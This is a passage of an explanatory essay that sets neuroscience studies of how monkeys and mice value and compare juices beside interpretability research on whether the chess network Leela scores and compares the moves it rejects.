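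Call the preferred juice A and the other one B. If the amounts are equal, the monkey usually takes A, but it takes B if there is enough of it. Shi, Ballesta and colleagues (2022), in *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, measure this exchange rate by fitting a curve to the choices:

$$P(\text{B}) = \Phi\!\left(a_0 + a_1 \ln\frac{q_B}{q_A}\right)$$

Here $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the amounts of the two juices, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The fit gives two useful numbers. The *relative value*,

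$$\rho = e^{-a_0/a_1},$$

is the ratio of B to A at which the monkey takes each juice half the time. The *steepness*, $a_1$, shows how consistent the choices are.

Suppose ρ is 2.5, so that one unit of A is worth 2.5 units of B. With a steepness of 4, the monkey takes two units of B over one of A 19% of the time, and three units of B 77% of the time. If the steepness falls to 2, these figures become 33% and 64%. The monkey's preference still switches at 2.5 units of B, but its choices are noisier.

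The monkey could produce this curve by mapping pictures directly to eye movements, without calculating values. Economists often describe people as if they were maximizing a value, without claiming that anything in the brain represents it. To tell whether the monkey calculates values, researchers also need recordings from neurons.

### Three groups of neurons

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded from the *orbitofrontal cortex*, a region at the front of the brain just behind the eyes, and found three types of neurons. *Offer value* neurons track the value of one juice, *chosen value* neurons track the value of whichever juice the monkey takes, and *chosen juice* neurons indicate which juice it takes. The table shows what each type would track for a monkey with a relative value of 2.5, with values in units of B.

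| Offer | Offer value A | Offer value B | Chosen juice | Chosen value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A or 1B | 2.5 | 1 | A | 2.5 |
| 1A or 2B | 2.5 | 2 | A | 2.5 |
| 1A or 4B | 2.5 | 4 | B | 4 |
| 2A or 4B | 5 | 4 | A | 5 |

To classify a neuron, researchers average its firing rate for each combination of offer and choice. If the rate differs between combinations, they fit it to each candidate variable and pick the one that explains the most variation. According to Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, these three variables explained the neurons' activity significantly better than many others, including the total value of the two juices and the difference between them. Some neurons fire less as the value rises.

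The three groups are about equally common. The main data set that Shi and colleagues analysed contained 183 offer value neurons (35% of the total), 174 chosen value neurons (34%) and 160 chosen juice neurons (31%).

Only the offer value neurons encode the value of a rejected option in this task. In the first two rows of the table, the monkey takes one unit of A, and only the amount of B, the rejected juice, changes. The chosen value stays at 2.5 and the chosen juice stays A, while offer value B doubles from 1 to 2. A network's value head resembles a chosen value neuron in that it does not score the rejected option.

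In other brain regions, signals for chosen value can occur without signals for offer values. *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices* compares recordings from two regions in the same monkeys. The anterior cingulate recordings contained signals for chosen value, which were sustained, and for the eye movement, but apparently none for offer values. *Neuronal activity in the gustatory cortex during economic choice* reports signals in the region that processes taste for the value of the juice the monkey expected to receive, and interprets them as related to consuming it. A researcher who recorded only from these regions could find strong value signals and still have no evidence that the brain assigns values to rejected options.

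Offer value neurons have two further properties that option scores in a network might share. First, their activity depends on the juice rather than its position on the screen or the movement needed to get it. In a network that answers multiple-choice questions, a similar score would stay with an answer when an experimenter moved it to another place in the list. Second, they show *menu invariance*, which means that a neuron that tracks the value of apple juice responds the same way whether the alternative is grape juice or water. If every option keeps the same value whatever the alternatives are, choosing the option with the highest value can't produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

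### The same firing rate can stand for different values

Offer value neurons also adapt to the range of values on offer. In *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017) explain why this could distort a comparison between goods. Suppose amounts of juice A range from 0 to 2 units and amounts of juice B from 0 to 5, and the neurons for each juice use their full range of firing rates. One unit of A then produces half the maximum rate, as do 2.5 units of B. If amounts of B now range from 0 to 10, the neurons for B adapt, and it takes 5 units of B to produce half the maximum. If the brain simply compared the two firing rates, the value of one unit of A would double from 2.5 to 5 units of B.

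To test this, Rustichini and colleagues halved or doubled the range of one juice midway through each of 220 sessions. If the choice depended on comparing raw firing rates, the relative value of the juices would have differed by a factor of two between the halves of a session. The ratio of the relative values in the two halves averaged 1.006, so something between the offer value neurons and the choice corrects for the adaptation. They suggest that the brain rescales the connections from these neurons according to the ranges of the two juices. They also prove that, for neurons that respond linearly, adaptation gives the best average payoff even with this correction, because adaptation spreads the available values over the neurons' whole range of firing, so noise in the firing causes fewer mistakes.

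Equal activations in a network therefore do not necessarily mean equal option scores. The activation of a unit for option A might rise by 1 for every 10 percentage points in the chance of winning, while the activation of a unit for option B rises by 1 for every 20. Later weights could correct for the difference. Researchers need to convert both activations to the same scale before comparing or exchanging them.

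### What changes when the options appear one at a time

Shi and colleagues also gave monkeys a version of the task in which the second offer appeared after the first had vanished, so the monkeys had to remember the first offer and could compare the two only once they saw the second. In this version, the chosen value neurons first tracked the value of whichever offer was on the screen, whether or not the monkey later chose it, and tracked the chosen value only afterward. The label "chosen value" therefore describes these neurons accurately only at certain times. A network that processes options one after another might also use the same unit for different scores at different steps.

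The activity of chosen juice neurons suggests how the comparison works. In trials where A was offered first, neurons that signal a choice of B fired less just before B appeared if the offer of A had been more valuable. The first offer thus seems to set a handicap that the second must overcome. This resembles a threshold rule, but the threshold varies with the value of the first offer, so accepting or rejecting the second amounts to comparing the two.

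The monkeys chose less consistently when the offers came one at a time. They also favoured the second offer. Their choices alone can't show whether the second juice seemed more valuable or the comparison was biased towards it. The recordings helped to distinguish these possibilities:

- The offer value signals were weaker with sequential offers, and they were weaker by more in sessions where consistency fell further. The noisier choices therefore seem to come partly from the scores.
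- Offer value neurons gave a juice about the same value whether it came first or second. The bias towards the second offer was instead related to the activity of the chosen value and chosen juice neurons, which suggests that it arises during the comparison.

These are only correlations, and weak ones, mostly between 0.1 and 0.3.

The monkeys also took the preferred juice more often than when both offers appeared together. This bias did not show up in the offer value or chosen value neurons. Shi and colleagues suggest that a monkey that had forgotten its decision, or had not finished making it, sometimes defaulted to the preferred juice. A network could similarly compare its options and then override the result in a later layer, so a choice that sometimes goes against its internal scores doesn't rule out an earlier comparison.

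In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (2019), Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues showed monkeys two pictures in sequence, each representing a value. When the second picture appeared, many neurons encoded the difference between the two values. A selector could use this difference more directly than an offer value, but researchers would still have to show that the choice depends on it.

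### Disrupting the comparison with a weak current

Recordings can't establish that dependence, so researchers have also interfered with the neurons. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) passed a very weak electric current of 5 to 15 microamps through the orbitofrontal cortex of two monkeys. The offers came one at a time, and the current was on during the first offer in 49 sessions and during the second in 42. In each session, a random half of the trials had no current and served as a baseline.

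Current during the second offer made the curve less steep, meaning the monkeys chose less consistently. It had little effect on the relative value (the ratio at which they switched between juices) or on the bias between the first and second offers. Current during the first offer did not make choices less consistent, but it slightly increased the order bias.

Ballesta and colleagues argue that the noisier choices are best explained by a noisier comparison, rather than by noisier values or interference with the eye movement. Their case against a change in the values rests partly on an earlier experiment with stronger currents. At 25 and 50 microamps, the current pushed choices towards the juice with the wider range of values. This would be expected if the current raised the activity of offer value neurons, because adaptation makes the same rise in firing stand for more value when the range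 is wider. The weak current caused no such push. It also made choices noisier only during the second offer, which was the only time the monkeys could compare the offers, although they had to assess both. Interference with the eye movement is less likely because this region has no known signals for eye movements and response times did not change.

The current did not make the monkeys leave more trials unfinished, choose one side more often or repeat their previous choice more often. These results count against two other explanations, that the monkeys had stopped paying attention or had fallen back on a habit.

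This is good evidence that the region contributes to the comparison, but not conclusive. During the second offer, the monkey also has to remember the value of the first, and the current could have made that memory noisier without shifting it up or down on average. If the circuit that compares the values also stores the first one, it may be hard even in principle to tell a disrupted comparison from a noisier memory. As Ballesta and colleagues acknowledge, other brain regions may also take part in the comparison.

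Unexpectedly, currents of 5 to 15 microamps and of 125 microamps made choices noisier, but currents of 25 and 50 did not. Ballesta and colleagues suspect that the weakest currents mainly activate small inhibitory neurons and so upset the balance between excitation and inhibition. At 125 microamps, the current may also have affected nerve fibres leading to other regions. An experimenter who tried only a medium current would have missed the effect on the comparison, which is a reason to test several strengths when intervening in a network.

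The effects of shutting down a region completely are harder to interpret. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, used light to silence a similar region in seven mice while they chose between two drinks. The relative value of the drinks shifted erratically from session to session, and choices became noisier. The same light had no clear effect on three mice without the light-sensitive protein. The experiment shows that mice need this region to choose normally, but not whether they need it to represent the values, to compare them or both. With the region silenced, the mice relied more on simple habits, such as repeating their last choice. A network with a large part removed might also fall back on another rule, and its choices would then be weak evidence of how the intact network chooses.

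Ballesta and colleagues also use their result to argue against Hayden's suggestion that animals choose by accepting or rejecting one item at a time. They argue that if the monkeys had been making a separate decision about the first offer, current during that offer should have affected their choices too. But the researchers had designed the amounts so that the first offer was rarely good or bad enough to determine the choice by itself, so the task encouraged the monkeys to wait and compare. Monkeys might still accept or reject items separately in tasks where the first item is usually acceptable.

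### False positives and rival theories

Researchers can easily find value signals that aren't there. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, examined claims that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent the values of particular actions. Most of the evidence came from animals learning which action brought more reward. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein describe two problems with this evidence.

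The first is that both neural activity and learned values change slowly. Suppose an animal learns over 400 trials that moving left brings more reward, so the value it assigns to moving left gradually rises. A neuron whose firing drifts upwards for an unrelated reason will correlate with that value. A standard significance test treats the trials as independent observations, which greatly overstates the evidence that two slow trends provide. One remedy is to compare the neuron's activity with values from other sessions, which can't have influenced it. If the values from its own session fit no better than those, the correlation isn't evidence of a value signal.

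The second problem is that experiments meant to separate action values from other quantities in the decision failed to do so. For example, a neuron that tracks the difference between two actions' values will correlate positively with one value and negatively with the other. If a test has a 50% chance of detecting each correlation, independently of the other, it will detect exactly one of them in half of these neurons. Researchers might then misclassify that half as tracking a single action's value.

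*Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021) replies to this critique. It agrees that slow changes in both quantities often make a genuine correlation hard to demonstrate, but maintains that several brain regions represent action values. The dispute matters less for offer value neurons because the amounts in the juice task change unpredictably from one trial to the next, so a slow drift in firing won't usually match them. The second problem can still arise, so it matters that offer value fitted the recordings better than the difference in value did.

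Researchers also disagree about what the orbitofrontal cortex does. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, contrasts the theory that it represents the values of options with the theory that it represents *task states* (the situation the animal is in and how its actions lead to other situations). Some neurons in the region encode the current rule of a task, which isn't the value of any option. Animals with damage to the region can still learn which objects bring rewards, though this seems to require values.

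Value theorists reply that an animal may use different values to choose than to learn. They can also point to experiments in which a monkey eats its fill of one food and then chooses between objects that stand for different foods. Healthy monkeys mostly avoid the food they have just eaten, while monkeys with damage to the central part of the region tend to keep choosing it. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai propose that the region's main function is to compute the identity and value of goods.

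The task-state theory also has problems. Other regions seem to represent task states too, and monkeys with extensive damage to the orbitofrontal cortex performed normally on a task that required them to track a hidden strategy. Some researchers combine the theories by suggesting that the orbitofrontal cortex sets or updates the values of task states.

These theories are partly compatible, because task-state theorists accept that the region helps calculate values. The region can contain offer value neurons even if value isn't its main function. But the debate shows that a signal can fit one theory well when researchers have tested it against only a few alternatives. A unit in a chess network that seems to score a sacrifice might instead detect that the opponent's king is exposed. It could pass as a value unit in a test that considered only move values, but fail if the test also included king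 safety.

### How to test a network

Researchers can adapt these experiments to networks and control them much more precisely, because they can record every unit, run the same input many times and change a single activation. Suppose a network gives moves A and B scores of 0.8 and 0.5 and plays A. Five tests would help establish whether it compares the two scores.

**The values need to vary independently.** Experimenters can vary the amounts of two juices separately, but the values of chess moves often rise and fall together, because most moves are good in a winning position. Researchers can search a large collection for positions where B's value varies while A's stays about the same, and for others where the reverse holds. A chess engine can supply approximate values, but the network's own scores can be inaccurate and so differ from the engine's. Neuroscientists have the same problem with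 monkeys, so they infer the relative value of two juices from a monkey's own choices.

**Separate the score from the choice.** A unit that signals "play B" will be more active when B is good, so it can look like a score for B. Researchers can include both in a regression:

$$h = \beta_0 + \beta_A V_A + \beta_B V_B + \beta_P P_B + \text{error}$$

Here $h$ is the unit's activation, $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the values of moves A and B, and $P_B$ is the network's probability of playing B. If the unit encodes the value of B, $\beta_B$ should be clearly different from zero, while $\beta_A$ and $\beta_P$ should be near zero.

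If the choice depends only on the difference between the values, holding the probability fixed also holds the difference fixed, so the two values can only rise and fall together. This regression then can't distinguish a score for B from a score for A or from the sum of both, so researchers should also compare positions directly. The table shows how different quantities would change if the values started at 0.8 and 0.5. The network prefers A in every case.

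| What the unit tracks | A and B both rise by 0.2 | Only A rises by 0.2 | Only B rises by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of B | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Value of the chosen move | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Sum of the values | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| B's value minus A's | 0 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

The three columns together identify a score for B, but no single column does. The probability of playing B rises and falls with the last row, but by different amounts.

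One test is to raise only the rejected move's score. If the chosen move A is at 0.8 and the rejected move B is at 0.5, B should need an increase of 0.3 before the network switches to it. If A is at 0.6, an increase of 0.1 should be enough. Researchers can predict the switch point for many positions and check the predictions. If the network has a constant bias towards A, every switch should take the same extra amount.

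Increasing a "play B" signal can produce a similar pattern, because the increase may also have to be larger when A is far ahead, so researchers should repeat the test with the suspected selector's output held at its original value. If the network still switches to B, the score must reach the network's output by another route.

**Swapping the two scores**, so that A has 0.5 and B has 0.8, should make the network play B. The highest score and the sum don't change, so a value head that depends on either should keep the same output. This makes a swap gentler than a large increase, which might create activations that never occurred in training. Researchers have to swap the scores in common units because, as range adaptation illustrates, the same activation can represent different scores. If one unit of activation means 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B, A's score of 0.8 corresponds to an activation of 8,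 but B needs only 4 to represent the same score. Copying the 8 to B would give it a score of 1.6.

The experiment with weak current suggests that if researchers disable the suspected selector, a probe should still be able to read both scores, but the network should choose less reliably between them, especially when they are close. If the switch point moves consistently in one direction while choices remain just as reliable, the intervention has probably altered a score or added a bias. A chess network usually gives the same output for the same position, so researchers would measure its reliability across many positions with similar gaps between the scores of A and B.

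Partly weakening the selector may be more informative than removing it. Researchers should also check that the network still plays legal moves and has not started following a simple rule, such as always capturing or, in a multiple-choice task, always giving the first answer.

### Controls for the probes

Most of these tests rely on a probe to find the scores, so a false positive from the probe would undermine the rest of the test. Research on value signals in animals suggests some controls beyond the usual baselines.

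Successive positions in a chess game are nearly identical, much like successive trials in a learning experiment, so researchers should train a probe on some games and test it on others. To estimate how well the probe would do by chance, they can pair each game's activations with the move values from a different game, keeping the positions in order. Shuffling individual positions would destroy the slow changes that cause false positives, making chance performance look worse than it is. Questions written from the same template pose a similar problem for language models, so they should all go in either the training set or the test set.

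Researchers should report the probe's accuracy separately for rejected options, because a probe that does well overall may be reading the value of the chosen move or scoring every move by how good the position is. A stricter test requires the probe to predict B's value better than a model given the chosen move's value and all the output probabilities. The probe should also work when B is good for a reason absent from its training data.

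When researchers test many units, some will also pass by chance. If they test 5,000 units unrelated to B's value, and each has a 1% chance of passing, about 50 will pass. They can remove most of these by choosing units using half of the games and testing them on the other half.

### What each mechanism predicts

The table below gives each mechanism's predictions for a network that plays A. Where a mechanism uses scores, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.5. In *independent scoring*, the network scores each move separately and only the programmer's code picks the largest score. In the race, a learned component detects which total reaches the finish first. The threshold rule considers A first and accepts any move that scores at least 0.4. The third column refers to A's signal before the output softmax, because the softmax would make A's output depend on B's signal under any mechanism.

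| Mechanism | Is there a score for B? | A's signal when B rises to 0.7 | Choice when B rises to 0.9, or after a swap | Effect of disabling the suspected selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit comparison | Yes | May weaken | B | Scores remain, but close choices become unreliable |
| Independent scoring | Yes | No change | B | There is no learned selector to disable |
| Race | Yes, as a speed or a running total | No change | B | Totals still grow, but the network can't tell which finished first |
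| Threshold rule | Only if the network evaluates B | No change | A | The network no longer tells acceptable moves from unacceptable ones |
| Direct mapping | No | There is no score to raise | There are no scores to raise or swap | Choices change only where certain features are present |

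## Whether Leela Chess Zero scores the moves it rejects

Leela's policy network outputs a number for every legal move, including the moves it rejects. The output alone doesn't show whether these numbers come from a separate score for each move, or whether a learned selector has compared those scores. There is reasonable evidence that Leela processes rejected moves separately, but very little evidence that it compares them before the output softmax.

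### How the policy head computes a logit

Leela's transformer has one token for each of the 64 squares, so after the last layer every square has its own list of activations. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe how the policy head turns these into moves. It multiplies each square's activations by two learned matrices. One gives a vector q for the square as the start of a move, and the other gives a vector k for the square as a destination. The logit for moving from square i to square j is

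$$z_{i \to j} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where d is the length of the vectors. Doing this for every pair of squares gives a table of 4,096 logits. A fixed rule removes the illegal moves before the softmax. The older version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied uses small two-layer networks in place of the two matrices, but there too each logit depends on only two squares.

Suppose move A moves a knight from g1 to f3 and move B moves a pawn from d2 to d4. A's logit depends only on the final activations on g1 and f3, and B's only on those on d2 and d4. Changing the activations on d2 or d4 after the last layer can't affect A's logit, so the policy head does not compare the two moves. If Leela has a selector, it must be in the 15 layers before the head, where attention moves information between squares.

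Two moves by the same piece share a starting square, so they share the vector q. An experimenter who changes the activations on that square will change both logits, even if neither move's signal affects the other's.

According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), the policy head of BT4, a newer and larger version of Leela, learned from a search's visit counts, as AlphaZero's did. If two moves both win easily, nearly all the visits may go to one of them, and training then gives the other a low logit even though it is almost as good. Leela's output logits are therefore an imperfect measure of how good each move is, though its earlier layers might contain a better one.

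### Look-ahead along one line

Jenner and colleagues' evidence for look-ahead comes from about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves. Each puzzle has one winning move, a fairly obvious reply and a follow-up, which is the third move counting both players' moves.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" describes an experiment that replaced the activations on the third move's destination square with activations from a slightly altered position. In layer 10, this lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The paper also identifies an attention head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), that often carries information from the third move's destination square back to the first move's.

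Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares lines, and parts of their design would have made a comparison hard to see. They left out puzzles that Leela fails, explaining that there are many wrong lines it might be representing and only one right one. They also discarded altered positions that Leela rated as clearly better for the player. In many of these, the original move was no longer clearly best only because another move had become extremely good, for example because the opponent's queen now stood where the player could capture it. Discarding these positions was sensible for a study of look-ahead, but a test of comparison needs them, because it requires a rejected move to improve while the preferred move stays about as good as before.

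### Two lines at once

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used the same version of Leela to study positions with two candidate moves. He started from about 4 million puzzles and kept 609. In each of them:

- Leela gives two first moves, A and B, a probability of at least 30% each.
- After either move, it gives one reply at least 70%, and then one follow-up at least 70%.
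- The first and third moves of the two lines end on four different squares, so an experimenter can change each one separately.
- One of the two lines is the puzzle's solution, and that line doesn't end in checkmate, because Leela seems to process checkmates differently.

A and B are equal only in Leela's probabilities, although Cruz describes them as about equally good. The puzzles come from a collection in which only one move keeps the player's advantage, so the other move is normally a mistake. Any scores Leela has for these moves may therefore differ a lot from a chess engine's.

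Cruz found a small change to each position that made Leela less likely to choose either A or B. He then copied activations from the altered position into a run on the original, one square at a time. Replacing the activations at the destination square of B's first move consistently raised the log-odds of A, and vice versa. Replacing those at the destination of the third move often had the same effect, in both directions. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single line. They also varied between the four groups of puzzles Cruz plotted (36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles), and seemed largest in the groups where L12H12 matters most.

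He also set single entries in L12H12's attention pattern to zero to see which squares the head connects. The head moved information from line A's third move to its first, and from line B's third move to its first, but moved no significant information between the two lines. It also favoured the puzzle's best line in positions where Leela preferred a different move.

Checkmates may be an exception. Cruz looked for positions in which Leela's top two moves both lead to mate on the next move, but found none in the collection, so he built some by hand. In these, L12H12 also connected the third move of one line with the first move of the other. It is hard to know how much weight to give this, because the positions are very unusual and Leela didn't always play either mate in them.

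### How much the softmax explains

Cruz concludes that Leela considers both lines, and his results support that. They don't show that it compares them, because the output softmax would raise A's log-odds whenever B's logit fell. If a patch lowers B's logit by d and leaves every other logit alone, the log-odds of A rise by

$$\ln\frac{p_B + r}{p_B\,e^{-d} + r}$$

where $p_B$ is the original probability of B and r is the combined probability of all moves other than A and B. The table shows the result when A starts at 45%, B at 40% and the rest at 15%.

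| Fall in B's logit | Rise in A's log-odds | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.99 | 69% |
| B disappears | 1.30 | 75% |

The softmax alone can therefore produce an effect not much smaller than the 1.88 that Jenner and colleagues measured for a single line. The maximum effect depends on how much probability moves other than A and B have. Removing B altogether raises A's log-odds by only 0.56 if A and B start at 30% each, but by 3.2 if they start at 49% each.

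After the last layer, the softmax must account for the entire effect, because B's destination square isn't used to compute A's logit. Cruz's results for single lines seem to include an example. Patching squares outside the puzzle's line in the last layer often lowered the log-odds of the correct move. Most of these squares were the destination of Leela's top move in the altered position. The patch probably raised that move's logit, and the softmax then reduced the probability of the correct move.

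Patching an earlier layer could also change A's raw logit, since attention might still carry information from B's squares to A's. Log-odds don't distinguish this change from the effect of the softmax. A simple explanation for the effect of B's third move is that L12H12 carries less support to B's first move, so B's logit falls and the softmax raises A's probability. This explanation involves no comparison between A and B.

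### Feature pathways for the top two moves

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analysed all the layers of BT4 instead of selected squares and heads. Individual units in a transformer often respond to several unrelated things, so Lin and colleagues trained an approximate replacement for each attention and feed-forward part of the network. Each replacement rebuilds the original output from 16,384 *features*, of which only 30 are active on any square. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "the player's own pawn is here". The replacements explain more than 60% of the variance in every part of the network.

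For a given position and move, they build a *pathway* as follows:

1. They remove the contribution of each active feature in turn and record how much the probability of the move changes.
2. They keep the features with the most influence, which means the top 100 for their statistics and the top 200 for case studies.
3. They remove each of these features again and measure how much the activity of later features in the set changes, as a share of its original level.
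4. They connect the pairs in which this change is more than 10%.

They then compared the pathways of Leela's top two moves. *Overlap* is the number of features the two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. The last column of the table shows about how many features two sets of 100 would share at that overlap.

| Positions | Overlap | Shared features |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
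| Confident: top move leads by at least 80 percentage points | 1.63% | 3 |
| Confused: top move leads by at most 20 points | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start on the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | Fewer than 1 |

The higher overlap for moves from the same square fits the design of the policy head, which uses the same starting vector for both.

Lin and colleagues also defined two measures of influence. *Cohesion* is the average effect that removing a feature has on a later one in the same pathway, and *coupling* is the average effect on features in the other move's pathway. In confident positions, cohesion was 67.1% and coupling was 1.8%. They conclude that Leela reasons about candidate moves in parallel. In deeper layers, the influential features are increasingly concentrated on each move's starting and destination squares, which account for nearly all of their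 influence by the last layer.

The overlap figures are hard to interpret because Lin and colleagues chose the features by their effect on the moves' probabilities after the softmax. Suppose moves A and B together have nearly 100% of the probability. Any feature that raises A's probability must lower B's by the same amount. If the ranking includes only features that raise a move's probability, the two sets can't overlap, even if Leela calculates both moves from the same information. If it uses the size of the effect in either direction, the two sets will be identical, even if Leela scores the moves separately. Ranking features by their effect on each move's raw logit would avoid most of this problem.

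Coupling is better evidence, because it measures changes inside the network, before the output softmax. If the features for A strongly suppressed most of the features for B, coupling should be far from zero. But a selector might consist of only a few features. Two sets of 100 features form up to 10,000 pairs, so an average of 1.8% could come from 180 pairs with an effect of 100% and none in the rest. The effect is also signed, so increases and decreases could cancel in the average. The low coupling therefore counts against widespread inhibition between the two moves, but not against a small component that compares them.

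### A missed checkmate

One case study in Lin and colleagues' paper includes raw logits. White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8% but prefers a pawn capture on g7, so it rejects the mate.

BT4 strongly prefers the mate if the experimenters take White's pawn on g2 off the board, even though that pawn seems to have nothing to do with the mate. BT4 also strongly prefers the mate if they leave the pawn there and remove the network's "own pawn" feature on g2. The table gives each move's logit, followed by its probability.

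| Move | Original | Pawn off the board | Pawn feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 2.04 (28.8%) | 3.59 (91.7%) | 3.53 (90.6%) |
| Pawn takes g7 | 2.26 (35.8%) | −2.29 (0.26%) | −0.79 (1.20%) |
| Queen takes d7 | 1.95 (26.1%) | −1.42 (0.61%) | −2.24 (0.28%) |

The pawn feature lowers the logit for the mate and raises the logits for the two alternatives. When the feature is removed, the mate's logit rises by 1.49, while the other two fall by 3.05 and 4.19. These are raw logits, so the softmax can't be the cause. A shift in the overall level of the logits is also unlikely to be the cause, because the numbers in the table imply that the exponentiated logits of all the other legal moves add up to about 2.5 before the removal and 3.0 after it.

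A single feature can raise one move's logit and lower another's without any connection between the moves. The pawn feature could add 3.05 to one alternative's logit and 4.19 to the other's, and subtract 1.49 from the mate's, all by separate routes. Removing it would then produce exactly these results, even if the two alternatives had not been inhibiting the mate.

Lin and colleagues traced parts of two such routes. Removing the pawn feature reduced the activity of a feature for queen exchanges by 37%, which suggests that the network then treats White's queen as unprotected and so favours moving it. Turning down the queen-exchange feature directly raised the probability of the mate by 3.6 percentage points and that of the queen's capture on d7 by 2.0. The second route concerns a threat from the opponent's rook, which the network registers on g7 instead of g2 once the pawn feature is removed.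 Copying that signal to g7 in the original position lowered the probability of the pawn capture from 35.8% to 32.6%.

Both effects are small compared with those in the table. The first is also in the wrong direction for the queen's capture on d7. Turning down the queen-exchange feature made that capture more likely, but removing the pawn feature lowered its logit by 4.19. Most of the change therefore remains unexplained, and inhibition between the moves could still account for some of it.

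Another experiment in the same position comes closer to changing the score of a single move. The queen's capture is mate partly because Black's rook doesn't defend h7. BT4 has a feature that marks the squares the rook defends, and Lin and colleagues copied its activity onto h7. The mate's probability fell from 28.8% to 9.3%. If the moves don't affect each other before the softmax, the probabilities of all the other moves should have risen by the same factor, to about 46% for the pawn capture and 33% for the queen's capture on d7. If the actual probabilities differ from these, either the moves are linked inside the network or the copied feature affects some of the other moves directly.

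### Concepts in AlphaZero and Leela

Studies of the concepts that these networks learn provide less evidence about rejected moves. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* used linear probes to find human chess concepts in AlphaZero's activations. A concept such as king safety describes the position as a whole, so a probe for it gives the same number whichever move is under consideration. Lin and colleagues found features in BT4's last layer that also don't distinguish between moves. These features become active on squares across the board when the predicted value of the position is very high or very low.

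Lin and colleagues report that Schut and colleagues (2025) later found concepts specific to AlphaZero that people could learn. This shows that the network has chess knowledge beyond the usual human concepts, but not that it applies this knowledge separately to each available move.

Poupart's 2024 study is more relevant because it looked for features in Leela that distinguish optimal from suboptimal lines of play. Such features could serve as option scores. But if the network receives positions from the two lines as separate inputs, the features may only show that Leela recognises a bad position after it has been reached. To show that Leela scores a bad line before rejecting it, researchers would have to find the same features while the network processes the position where it chooses between the lines.

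### Evidence for separate scores

There is fairly good evidence that Leela has separate signals for some of the moves it rejects, and that these signals reflect more than the move's surface features. In Cruz's puzzles, the signal for each candidate move depends on its own follow-up. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, also found that Leela still represents the follow-ups to correct moves it finally rejects, and that these representations affect its output.

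It is less clear that the signals measure how good a move is. An option score should respond to any good reason for or against a move, and the missed mate offers some evidence that these signals do. The mate works because White's bishop guards h7 and Black's rook doesn't. Lin and colleagues found three features that carry information about the bishop to the h7 square. Blocking this information lowered the probability of the mate from 28.8% to 23.4%, and pushing the features strongly in the opposite direction lowered it to 0.7%. The signal for this rejected move therefore responds to at least two separate facts about the position, in the direction a chess player would expect.

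But this is a single position, and the mate was almost Leela's first choice. Cruz's candidates also had probabilities of at least 30%. The network might have an accurate low score for a move to which it gives 1%, or it might have barely processed that move. Researchers could test this by probing the squares of unlikely moves for the values a chess engine gives those moves, but none of these studies did.

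### Evidence for a selector

The case for a learned selector is much weaker. Cruz's results and the low coupling that Lin and colleagues found are what one would expect if Leela scored each move separately and the softmax did the selecting. The only sign that rival moves affect each other is the behaviour of L12H12 in Cruz's handmade checkmates, and even there the connection might help both moves instead of making them compete.

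Leela may not need a selector, because the softmax already makes every move's probability depend on all the logits. If the network gives an immediate mate a logit of 15 and ordinary moves logits between 0 and 5, the mate gets almost all the probability, even if no earlier layer compared it with the alternatives. Training could still produce a selector, for example if one helped the network separate two close moves, but the task doesn't require one.

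The best hint that Leela compares moves comes from an informal experiment that Jenner described to Filan. In a few puzzles, either of two first moves started a sequence leading to checkmate. When the researchers interfered with one of the moves, Leela's evaluation of the position stayed high. When they interfered with both, it dropped by more than the two separate effects would suggest. Jenner interpreted this as a logical "or" or a maximum. A maximum would involve comparing scores, but an "or" could simply detect that at least one mate was available. Researchers could tell them apart by testing two winning moves of different strength, since only a maximum should vary with the strength of the better move. Even a maximum would not establish that Leela uses the comparison to choose a move, because the experiment measured only its evaluation of the position.

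Cruz's 609 puzzles would be a good place to look for a selector directly. Researchers could patch B's squares in each layer and record the raw logits of A and of several unrelated moves. Patching after the last layer must leave A's logit unchanged, which provides a check on the method. If patching an earlier layer raised A's logit but did not change the logits of the unrelated moves, something in the network would be linking A and B, though it might be a shared feature rather than a selector.

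## When Leela's position value and its chosen move disagree

Leela's value head and policy head read the same final activations, so if Leela plays a move because it has found a forced win, the value head should give a high chance of winning. If it gives a low chance, Leela may have picked the right move for another reason, such as the move looking natural.

### A test on composed puzzles

In 2024 an author writing as p.b. tested this prediction on chess compositions, which are puzzles invented rather than taken from games. p.b. collected 193,704 problems and discarded those with made-up rules, faulty solutions or more than one winning move. This left 1,895 puzzles, all with White to move and win, including 1,274 forced mates in fewer than ten moves.

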